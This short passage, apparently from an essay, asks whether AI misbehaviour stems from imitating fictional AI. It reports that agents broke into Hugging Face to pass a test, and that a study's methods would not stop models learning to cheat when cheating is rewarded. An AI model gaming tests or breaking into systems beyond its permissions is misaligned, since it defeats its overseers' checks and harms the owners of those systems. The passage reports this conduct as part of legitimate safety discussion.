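Imitating fictional AI is also a poor explanation for much of what agents did in the summer of 2026. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test, and they did not try to keep themselves running. Kutasov and colleagues say their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

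None of these studies gives novelists a reason to stop writing about machines like AM. Removing text about AI from the training data helped much less than adding examples of AI behaving well, which developers can write themselves.
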